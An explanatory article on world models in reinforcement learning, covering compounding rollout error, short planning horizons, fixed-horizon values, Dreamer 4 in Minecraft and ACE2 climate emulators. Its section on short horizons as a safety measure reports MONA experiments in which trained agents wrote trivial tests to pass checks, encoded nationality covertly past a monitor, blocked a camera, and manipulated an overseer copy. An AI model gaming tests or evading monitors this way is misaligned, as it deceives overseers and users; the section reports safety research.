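# World models that predict coarse long-run outcomes without simulating every step

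## World models, rollouts and how errors build up

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions. An agent can use it to test plans before acting, roughly as a chess player looks a few moves ahead, and choose between them by their predicted results. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds. It treats Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1990 design, as the first modern form because Dyna combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber used the term early on for an extra module, attached to a controller, that learned to predict future inputs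 from past inputs and actions. In a 2018 paper, he and David Ha trained agents entirely inside such a learned simulation, and much of the current work descends from that paper.

Researchers still disagree about what else the term should cover. Some world models generate video, while others, such as DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, predict only the quantities that a search through possible moves needs. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared 200 papers on world models with the abilities of a traditional simulator. They concluded that current generative models sample likely-looking futures and do not solve for how a physical system evolves. The common core is a probability distribution over the next state, given the present state and an action. *PAN* (PAN Team, 2025) describes using such a model as running "thought experiments" on alternative plans.

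### A field, a decision problem and a rollout

In an invented example, an agent waters a field once a day. Heavy watering produces more growth that day than light watering, but it also adds 0.1 units of salt to the soil, while light watering adds none. The salt stays in the ground, and the crop fails when the salt reaches 30 units. If the agent waters heavily every day, the crop fails on day 300.

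A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to write down such a problem. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes, defines an MDP by five parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. In the field, the state would include soil moisture, salt, plant size and the weather, and the reward would be the day's growth.

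A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, for instance "water heavily whenever the topsoil is dry". The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which the weight of a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, growth 300 days from now counts for about 5% of the same growth today. A value function is a learned estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow from a state. For a policy π and rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the quantity it estimates is

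$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

This single number may take a failed crop into account, but it carries no description of the failure.

Agents rarely observe the full state. In the usual arrangement, which Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent keeps an internal state, updates it after every action and observation, and has a policy that uses it to choose the next action. The internal state is called a latent state when it is a learned numerical summary of observations and the model makes its predictions in terms of it. Suppose that the agent has only a camera over the field. The picture may look much the same on day 10, when the soil holds 1 unit of salt, and on day 200, when it holds 20. The agent can tell the two days apart only if its summary keeps some record of past watering. Whether a latent state is good enough therefore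 depends on what it is used for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that matters for choosing a safe action.

To plan, the agent starts from its current latent state and a candidate sequence of actions, such as thirty days of heavy watering. The model predicts the state and reward after one day, then uses that predicted state as the input for the second day, and so on for H steps. This series of predictions is a rollout. The agent adds up the discounted rewards along it, often using a value function to estimate the rewards after step H, and does the same for other candidates. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real field and plans again.

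Wang and colleagues distinguish this from two other uses of a world model. In learning from imagination, a policy trains on rollouts, and the deployed policy may never use the model. In evaluation, the model rates policies or generates test situations but issues no actions. Rollout errors matter in both uses too.

Daily replanning stops execution errors from building up, since each new plan starts from a fresh observation. But the agent still needs a prediction that reaches day 300 to compare how heavy and light watering on day 1 would affect the crop's survival. With a ten-step rollout, it would not foresee the failure until day 290, when the soil would already contain 29 units of salt.

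### How much error a rollout can gather

Let e be the largest error the model makes in a single step from a correct state. Let L be the model's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant, which means that if two input states are a distance d apart, the model's predictions from them are at most L × d apart. A step shrinks differences between states when L is below 1 and can stretch them when L is above 1.

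After one step, the gap between prediction and truth is at most e. In every later step the gap has two sources. The model is working from a slightly wrong state, which turns the old gap into at most L times the old gap. And even from the correct state it would have been off by up to e. So the bound is e after one step, Le + e after two, and L²e + Le + e after three. After H steps the gap is at most

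$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

The closed form on the right comes from multiplying the sum by L and subtracting the original sum, which cancels all but the end terms. When L = 1, every term in the sum equals e, so the bound is eH.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a fixed sequence of actions in both deterministic and stochastic worlds. When the world and the model each give a probability distribution over next states, they measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They also showed that L can be the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the world's. The bound is tight for deterministic linear dynamics, so no formula that uses only e, L and H can improve on it. For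 other dynamics, actual errors may be far below the bound because some of them cancel.

Measured rollouts show behaviour of each kind. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested four types of model on simple physical scenes, giving them the actions but no fresh observations during the rollout. One of them, MoSim, computes each state from the preceding state alone. Its error was relatively low at first, then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three changed much less as the rollout got longer. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell late in the rollout, probably because the object had come to rest and its state was easier to predict. The tests did not measure L, but MoSim's exponential error growth is consistent with stretching dynamics, and the late fall in error on the spinning-object task is consistent with shrinking dynamics.

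*Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a driving study, ran a latent model through the exact action sequences that the car had executed, so differences in behaviour could not explain a mismatch. The predictions stayed close to the record over a short stretch but drifted further from it at greater depth. As they drifted, the model gave too much probability to very bad rewards of the kind that collisions and running off the road produce. Rollouts of moderate length improved learning, but long ones biased the value estimates. For video, the useful range can be very short. In a comparison in *PAN*, the picture quality of ordinary video generators could deteriorate badly within five to eight steps, each a short clip.

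### What happens when a model is fed its own impossible outputs

The derivation implicitly assumes that the model's error stays small throughout a rollout. A model learns from states that occurred, and its error is small on states like those. In a rollout, it soon has to predict from states it produced itself, some of which could never occur. For example, a model of the field might predict soil that is both flooded and cracked. No training example shows what follows such a state, so the next prediction may be far off, and the model then uses that prediction as its next input.

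*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) bases a demonstration on Shooter, a small video game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns 10 more. The bullseyes slide back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so when a bullseye is in the middle, it can't predict which way the bullseye will move. It can predict everything else in the game perfectly. The agent can still score without hitting a bullseye, since a hit anywhere on a target earns points.

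The model with the lowest possible one-step error misplaces a bullseye and so produces an image that the game never would. Its predictions from that image are worse, and the next image is stranger. Within a few steps the model predicts that the targets are probably gone, which makes it useless for planning. Talvitie then presents a second model that makes the same errors on real images but still predicts sensibly from a faulty one, so its rollouts recover. The two models have the same e in the bound, so a one-step accuracy test on real data would score them equally. They differ in L, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small departure from reality.

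Much newer systems have the same weakness. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) attributes drift in video models to a mismatch between training, where the context is clean, real frames, and use, where it is the model's own output. An obvious remedy is to train on that output. Talvitie analysed one such method, Hallucinated Replay, which runs the model beside the real environment and trains it to predict the true next state from its own mistaken one. He also found that when the environment is random, comparing a sampled rollout with what happened can penalise correct predictions. Suppose that a single fair coin flip fixes the state permanently, and the coin lands heads while a perfect model samples tails. The model then correctly predicts that tails will stay tails, but the training procedure counts this as an error.

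Similar training does work for some purposes. *HorizonDrive* (2026) trained a driving simulator to recover from its own rollouts. The simulator's image quality held steady over 19 successive chunks of video, while a rival method's declined throughout. Quality was measured with FID, which scores how closely a set of images resembles real ones. A crisp picture of a car in the wrong lane can score well, so the result is evidence that the simulator keeps producing plausible images, but little evidence that it predicts the right future.

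Planning makes the effect of model errors worse, because a planner searches for the plan with the best predicted result, and a plan can rank first because the model overestimates its result. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists this problem alongside compounding error and reviews remedies, including compact latent states, uncertainty estimates, short rollouts and models with several levels. It concludes that several of these have proved useful, but none removes the problem.

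### The field on day 300

Suppose the agent's model of the field has a one-step error of e = 0.02 for every quantity it tracks, each in its own units. The quantities differ in L. An error about soil moisture fades, say by a tenth each day, because wet ground drains and dry ground gets watered. An error about salt stays the same size because the salt stays in the soil. An error about the fine detail of the weather grows by a tenth each day. The bound then gives the following.

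| Quantity | L | Day 10 | Day 50 | Day 100 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.199 | just under 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| Salt | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Weather detail | 1.1 | 0.32 | 23 | 2,756 | about 5 × 10¹¹ |

The moisture error stays below 0.2 however long the rollout. The weather figure of 5 × 10¹¹ is a bound on the error, and it no longer rules anything out because it is larger than the difference between any two states of the weather. By day 300 all detail is lost, and the model's forecast for a particular afternoon is no better than a guess from the season's averages.

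The true salt level on day 300 is 30 units, and the model predicts somewhere between 24 and 36. It therefore places the crop's failure between day 250 and day 375, which is too imprecise for booking a harvest crew but good enough for choosing between heavy and light watering. These ranges assume the worst case, in which the model errs by 0.02 units in the same direction every day. If the daily errors were independent and averaged zero, they would largely cancel, and the typical error on day 300 would be about 0.35 units (0.02 times the square root of 300). Learned models often do have a steady bias, though, so the larger error should be taken seriously. A daily error of 0.02 is tiny beside 30 units but is a fifth of the daily dose, and a model that left out the salt altogether would be wrong by only 0.1 units a day.

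Predicting a path is therefore a different task from predicting a slow total. The path is the whole sequence of days with their weather, moisture and growth. The salt is a slow variable, a quantity that changes little at each step but a great deal over a long period. It can stay roughly predictable long after the path can no longer be predicted.

This depends on each heavy watering adding the same dose of salt whatever the weather, as it does in the example. If rain washed salt out of the soil, errors in the weather forecast would cause errors in the salt forecast. The salt forecast might still be accurate if only the average rainfall mattered and that average was predictable, but not if a single flood could flush the soil clean.

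A step-by-step model can also mispredict the salt when the real salt is perfectly predictable. Most learned models take in the whole state at once. By day 100 of the rollout, the weather part of that state may be nonsense, and a network that wasn't trained on such input can get the salt wrong too, for the same reason that the targets vanished in Shooter. A bound on the error of the whole state has to use the worst L, which here is 1.1, and then it guarantees nothing about any part of the state. Predicting the salt alone, a month at a time, takes ten steps where the daily model takes 300. With L = 1, this helps only if the error of a monthly step is below 0.6 units, the most that thirty daily errors could add up to.

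Discounting offers another way out, at a price. Asadi and colleagues also bounded the error in the value of a fixed course of behaviour. With K for the sensitivity of the reward to the state, it is at most

$$\frac{\gamma K e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

The sum behind this formula converges only if γL is below 1. For weather-like detail with L = 1.1, a discount factor of 0.9 meets this condition but 0.99 does not. At 0.9, however, a reward on day 300 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the discount that limits the model's errors also makes the agent give almost no weight to the dead crop, even though the salt keeps accumulating. Wang and colleagues observe of short rollouts that what happens beyond the model's reliable range still matters for any decision with consequences there. Instead of ignoring the far future, an agent could simulate it more accurately or predict it coarsely.

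## The case for planning only a short way ahead

An agent with a flawed model can do better by planning only a short way ahead, because each extra step gives it more of the model's mistakes to act on. For example, an agent that looks ten days ahead may water a field better than one that looks 300 days ahead with the same model, even if what happens on day 300 matters.

### Long horizons and overfitting

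In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separate two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the problem and sets how much later rewards are worth. The guidance discount factor, γ, is the one the planner uses. The agent estimates a model from data, finds the best policy in that model using γ, and is then evaluated on the rewards it earns in the real world, discounted by γ_eval. Setting γ below γ_eval can save computing time, which would be the only reason to do it if the model were perfect. When the model is estimated, a lower γ can also reduce overfitting, which means picking a policy because it suits the accidents of a small sample.

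The risk of overfitting grows with the number of policies that could be chosen based on the data, and Jiang and colleagues prove that this number never falls as the discount factor γ rises. They hold the states, actions and rewards fixed and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. Near γ = 1 there are at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, as long as the highest reward is not available in every state. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

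Suppose the agent has n samples of each action in each state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value it loses by planning at γ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R+\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where |Π_γ| is the count of policies. The first term is the price of short sight, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second is the price of a wrong model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, and that γ moves up as data accumulate.

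The bound is very loose as a guarantee. At γ_eval = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100R, so the bound is informative only when its two terms add up to less than that. Planning at 0.95 makes the first term 80R. With ten states, two actions, 95% confidence and all 1,024 policies counted, the second term stays above 20R until the agent has about 11,000 samples of every action in every state.

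The experiments are better evidence that the effect matters when data is scarce. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems of this size with γ_eval = 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 ten-step trajectories of random behaviour. On average the best γ was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose with more data. They found the same pattern in a tree search that had an accurate model but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the budget grew from 5,000 to 100,000 samples.

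The random problems contain nothing like the salt, though. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice soon fade and planning only a short way ahead loses little reward. The loss elsewhere depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and dynamics that limit it when the model is accurate, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

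### Short rollouts from real states

An agent can learn a thousand-step task from much shorter model rollouts. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) start each rollout from a state the agent has visited, and the model follows the current policy from there for only k steps. The policy trains on many of these short rollouts, and a value function trained alongside it estimates the reward from later steps.

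Let ε_m be the model's one-step error on states that the current policy visits, and ε_π the distance between this policy and the one that collected the data. Both are distances between probability distributions. After some algebra, the bound of Janner and colleagues on how far the branched rollouts can overstate the policy's real return becomes

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\varepsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

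The first term of the bound arises because the starting states come from an older policy, whose influence shrinks as branches get longer, and the second is the accumulated model error. Going from k steps to k + 1 lowers the bound only while γᵏε_π is greater than ε_m, where ε_π is the change in policy and ε_m is the model's error, so the best length is zero if ε_m exceeds ε_π. In a more cautious version of the bound, which uses only the model's error on the old data, the best length is always zero. Janner and colleagues justified using the model at all by measuring how well it predicted under new policies, and found that it generalised better with more training data.

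On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best results came from model rollouts that grew from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained a worse policy, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. The chosen length did not exceed 25 steps on any task. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 steps in the environment to match what a strong method without a model achieved in 3 million.

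### Rollout length in recent work

Several newer results also favour short horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the planning horizon of trained models on four control tasks and found the best setting between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default of 6, and planning took more than three times as long. The planner observes the real state and replans at every step, so accuracy 20 steps ahead matters little.

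The main counterexample comes from offline learning, where an agent has a fixed dataset and can't try anything out. Methods for this setting usually combine short rollouts with a penalty on unfamiliar actions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalty and found that short rollouts then failed. The training target for a rollout of H steps is

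$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H\hat Q(\hat s_H,\hat a_H)$$

where the r̂ are predicted rewards and Q̂ is the learned value of the final state and action. This end value tends to be too high when the data are thin, and the factor γᴴ sets how much of the excess gets through. At γ = 0.99, a 5-step rollout passes on 95% of it and a 300-step rollout passes on 5%. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, while roughly matching the leading methods overall.

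NEUBAY trains several models and stops a rollout when their predictions differ too much. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already based rollout length on the model's reliability around each state. The most defensible form of the short-horizon view is probably that a planner should look only as far ahead as its model is reliable. With many current models that is a couple of dozen steps at most, but it can be several hundred.

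A world model's one-step error may not show how well it plans over long distances. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of one world model on a navigation task, and the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst long-range planner. The versions also differed in how much history they took as input, so the difference in planning may not be due to one-step accuracy.

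### Short horizons as a safety measure

Another argument for short horizons would apply even if the model were perfect. If training never rewards an agent for the later results of its actions, it gives the agent no reason to plan for them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea as a remedy for reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. The paper focuses on multi-step hacks, such as disabling a check and later exploiting its absence.

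In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of an episode reinforces the actions that led up to it. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains each action only on its own immediate reward plus an approval score. An overseer sets the score by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing how things turned out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at any step a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence those too.

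They tested MONA in three small environments, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was scored on those tests. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
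- **Loans.** The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the wording, for instance by describing identical finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality missed this. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality.
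- **Boxes.** An agent on a grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. A far-sighted agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

When Farquhar and colleagues gradually lengthened the optimisation horizon in the box environment, the hack became more likely. But when they added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so the safest horizon depends on how good the overseer's foresight is.

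The source of the overseer's foresight also matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its result as the approval score. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that influenced the frozen copy. An overseer who scored actions by the outcomes a long-range world model predicted could recreate the same incentive.

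These environments are deliberately simple, and the two with language models last only two steps. They show that the mechanism works, but not how much ability a capable agent would lose. Farquhar and colleagues expect some loss, since MONA would probably have ruled out AlphaGo's famous move 37, which human experts did not recognize as good in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer. It doesn't prevent long-range planning that comes from elsewhere either, such as from a planner that searches through a world model when the agent is in use.

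### What short sight costs in the field

Suppose the farmer has to choose permanently between heavy and light watering, perhaps because the pipes are expensive to change. Light watering gives one unit of growth a day indefinitely. Heavy watering gives somewhat more each day until the crop dies on day 300. Growth on day 300 has a weight of about 0.049 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.95.

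Adding up the discounted growth, heavy watering wins if its daily advantage, as a fraction, is greater than

$$\frac{\gamma^{300}}{1-\gamma^{300}}$$

Suppose heavy watering makes a crop grow faster but kills it after 300 days. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, an agent would choose heavy watering if it increased daily growth by 5.2%. With a factor of 0.95, an increase of one part in five million would be enough. If the farmer counted 600 days of growth equally, heavy watering would have to double daily growth to break even. This calculation does not involve model error.

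Planning only a short way ahead does much less harm if the agent can change its plan later. With a ten-day rollout, it could still switch to light watering on day 290, though the soil would stay close to its limit. Short planning does serious harm when a choice can't be undone, or when damage continues after its cause has stopped, as it would if salt deep in the ground kept rising to the roots.

MONA could protect the crop from the first day if the overseer knew about the salt and gave heavy watering a lower score. But someone would still have to predict what heavy watering would do to the crop by day 300.

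### Whether a value function can cover the rest

A planner that uses short rollouts can still take long-run outcomes into account. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) describes how the TD-MPC planners search a few steps ahead, then rely on a learned estimate of the final state's value to cover everything after that. If that estimate were exactly right, a one-step rollout would be enough to choose the best action.

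However, a learned value function depends on the data it was trained on. If no field in the data was watered heavily for 300 days, the function has no example of the crop dying as a result. It also still discounts future rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.95, even an exact value function gives that failure almost no weight.

Even an accurate value leaves out a lot about what will happen. Suppose one field grows by 1 unit a day forever, and another grows by 1.052 units a day until it dies on day 300. At a discount factor of 0.99, both have a value of about 100, so an agent that sees only the value can't tell which field will die.

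Fixed-horizon value functions recover some of the missing information. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate value for each number of steps h:

$$v^h(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,v^{h-1}(s')\right],\qquad v^0(s)=0$$

Here s′ is the next state. Each value covers exactly h steps, so γ can be 1 and day 300 can count in full. Subtracting one horizon's value from the next gives the reward expected on the added day. For the healthy field, the 300-day and 301-day values are 300 and 301. For the doomed field, both are about 316, and the difference of zero means that growth has stopped.

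Fixed horizons also make learning more stable. An ordinary value function trains on its own predictions (bootstrapping), so errors can feed back into themselves until the estimates diverge. A fixed-horizon value trains on the value for a shorter horizon, and the chain ends at v⁰, which is known exactly. In a long chain, errors can still pass from shorter horizons to longer ones, since the value for day 300 depends on the values for all the shorter horizons.

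Learning 300 values also takes 300 updates per step. If the agent learns only every fifteenth horizon, it needs 20 value functions and about 34 operations per step, but it can then date the failure only to within a fifteen-day block. De Asis and colleagues note that this saving is not generally available when the agent is also improving its policy, because the best action can differ from one horizon to the next. Because the values sum only reward, the agent can use them to predict when growth will stop but not to identify salt as the cause. Identifying the cause would require forecasts of signals other than reward.

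## The case for step-by-step simulation with better models

A rollout that tracks the salt can show why growth will stop as well as when, which is one reason to keep the small step and build a better simulator. Supporters of this approach see compounding error as a fault of particular models. They would fix it by making each one-day prediction more accurate and less sensitive to errors in the previous day's prediction.

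### The advantages of a small step

A 300-day record of the field contains 300 examples of what one day's watering does, but only ten separate examples of what a month's watering does, each for a single schedule. With two choices a day, a 30-day month has 2³⁰ possible schedules, or about a billion. A one-day model that has learned the effect of each choice can predict the result of any schedule, including untried ones, by chaining its daily predictions. But it has to make thirty predictions in a row, while a monthly model makes one.

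Small steps also produce intermediate predictions that people can use and check. A planner can see on which day the predicted salt passes 30 units, and a person can check whether each day's increase matches the watering. Sometimes researchers can build such a check into the model. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) present a neural network that emulates the atmosphere in six-hour steps and exactly conserves the total mass of dry air and of moisture at every step. They trained one version on a reconstruction of the weather since 1940 and another on the output of SHiELD, a physics-based model. They argue that treating climate as the average of simulated weather also makes the emulator easier to interpret, since researchers can trace how El Niño, for example, changes the simulated rainfall.

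Climate scientists also have emulators that predict statistics directly, such as a year's average temperature. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, acknowledge that these can be quite accurate for some purposes, and that an emulator that advances six hours at a time needs more computation and training data. But they object that direct emulators often cover only a few variables and may not generalize from one climate scenario to another.

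### Repairs to the one-step model

More data and larger networks mainly reduce e, the one-step error in the bound on rollouts. Developers can reduce L, the model's sensitivity to small input errors, by training with a multi-step loss. The model starts from a real state and runs for k steps on its own predictions, and the loss measures how far its final prediction is from the real state k steps later. A model that amplifies its own small errors will have a high loss, even if its one-step predictions from every real state are accurate.

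ACE2 was trained on two steps at a time. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) trained a successor first on single steps, then on runs of 1 to 20 steps, where 20 steps cover five days. They chose the length at random and scored only the last step.

Longer runs create a new problem when the future is uncertain. A model that must give one answer, and pays for the square of its error, does best by predicting the average of all the possible outcomes. In weather this produces a blur that resembles no real day. The 2026 emulator therefore draws random samples, and its loss judges the spread of the samples as well as their distance from the truth. One ingredient of that loss is the continuous ranked probability score:

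$$\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

Here y is the real outcome, X and X′ are two independent samples from the model, and lower is better. In Talvitie's coin flip, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, a model that gives each side an equal chance scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average. A model that always predicts heads averages 0.5, as does one that always predicts the mean value of 0.5. The model with the right odds therefore gets the best expected score, even though half of its samples are wrong.

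Other world models put the randomness in the latent state. In Dreamer 3, one part of the latent state follows deterministically from the past, and the model samples the other part at each step. This lets a rollout follow one possible future, so the bullseye in Shooter moves either left or right instead of blurring across both positions.

Sampling helps less when the world itself is deterministic. In the SmallWorlds tests, Li and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.084 for Dreamer 3's model over 90 steps of a rotation task. MoSim's error was about 0.0000001, although MoSim is the model whose error grew exponentially with rollout length. If the error starts small enough, exponential growth can take a long time to matter. But MoSim's design suits smooth physical motion, and on the video game Pong it had the largest error of the four models, while a model trained with diffusion forcing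 had the smallest.

Diffusion forcing adds a different, random amount of noise to each frame of a training sequence, and the model learns to restore the clean frames. Noise often hides the finest detail of past frames, so the model can't rely on that detail, and its own small errors there should do less damage later. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses this method in Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that learns inside a video world model. During a rollout, Dreamer 4 also adds slight noise to the frames it has already generated.

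Many diffusion models predict the direction from the noisy image to the clean one. Hafner and colleagues found that this can leave subtle errors, which pile up when the model generates a long video frame by frame, so Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame directly, in compressed form. On generated videos of 384 frames, or about 20 seconds, the complete model scored 57 on FVD, a measure of realism on which lower is better, compared with 124 for the same architecture with the usual kind of prediction. However, they computed FVD on 16-frame pieces, so a video in which a house slowly turned into a different house could still get a good score.

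An ensemble of models, such as the one NEUBAY uses to determine when to stop a rollout, can help detect prediction errors but does not reduce them. Its members are trained on the same data from different random initializations, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. If all the members have learned the same mistake, they will agree and the error will go undetected.

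### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Dreamer 4's world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play at 20 frames a second. To test whether it responds correctly to actions, a person played inside it with a mouse and keyboard and attempted 16 tasks, such as digging a pit or building a wall. These tasks take many hundreds of actions. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, the large version of Oasis. Building tasks failed in Oasis because it generated large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

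Hafner and colleagues then trained an agent entirely on recordings and imagined play, and tested it in 1,000 episodes of the real game, each an hour long. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found diamonds without practising in the game. Murphy attributes the result to a more expressive model and a larger, more varied dataset, and notes that Dreamer 4's model is slower to sample from than its predecessors.

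Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. The agent's success is not evidence that the model can predict 24,000 steps, because in the real game the agent sees a real frame at every step. Hafner and colleagues also divided the job into a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, each with its own reward, and prompted the agent through them. They leave agents that find their own intermediate goals to future work. The discount factor is 0.997 per frame, so a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of an immediate one.

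The model's remaining failures matter more for slow outcomes than its success rate. It stays consistent only within its 9.6-second context. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear, or change when nobody has touched them. An inventory is a slow variable, like the salt in the field. A model can simulate placing a block correctly and still show the wrong number of blocks left.

### Climate emulators over decades and centuries

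Climate emulators run for far longer. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained ACE2 to predict two steps, then ran it from January 1940 to the end of 2020, about 118,000 steps. No model could correctly predict each day's weather over such a period, so they compared averages. For yearly global temperature, the version trained on reconstructed weather had an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Two runs of the physics-based SHiELD model, started from slightly different weather, had an R² of 0.97 with each other.

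Most of those 81 years were also in the training data. On ten years outside the training data, the version trained on SHiELD had errors in average climate that were typically 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two SHiELD runs. ACE2 also ran for 1,000 years, or about 1.5 million steps, under conditions that repeated every year, and its climate did not drift. By contrast, Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that about a third of the simulations by NeuralGCM, which combines physics with learned components, became unstable before reaching 30 years.

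ACE2 produced good climate averages even though its short-range forecasts were not the best. At five days, its temperature forecasts were about half a day behind those of a leading physics-based model, and about another day behind those of GraphCast, a learned weather model. Clark and colleagues saw a similar gap between short-range and climate skill while training ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 with a simple ocean attached. They ran 24 five-year simulations after each of 30 rounds of training and kept the version with the best climate. That version usually came before round 15, although the training loss might still have been improving at round 30. Choosing a model by its long simulations is therefore a separate way to improve its climate, provided that developers have long records to compare the simulations with.

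The 81-year run is less impressive as a long-range prediction than its length suggests, because ACE2 does not predict the ocean. At every step it receives the observed sea surface temperature and the carbon dioxide concentration, and the long-term trends in its output come largely from the ocean temperatures. This is like predicting a field's soil moisture for 300 days with a model that is given the true amount of salt each morning. Other emulators have since predicted the ocean as well. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) cites a system that couples an atmosphere emulator to a full-depth ocean emulator and produces realistic rollouts of more than a century.

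### Rising carbon dioxide and warmer oceans

A model can reproduce today's average climate indefinitely and still respond wrongly when something slowly pushes that climate in one direction. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) calls the first ability stability, and the ability to respond correctly to such a push robustness. It reports that work on stability is well developed, and argues that climate projection inherently involves predicting conditions outside the training data.

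ACE2 is not robust when carbon dioxide and ocean temperature change separately. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level but let the ocean warm as it really did, the emulator failed to reproduce much of the warming near the surface. It should have kept most of that warming, since air temperature near the surface depends mainly on the ocean. In later tests with the ocean 4°C warmer and carbon dioxide unchanged, ACE2 predicted that the land would cool. Carbon dioxide and ocean temperature had risen together in its training data, so the model had little basis for separating their effects.

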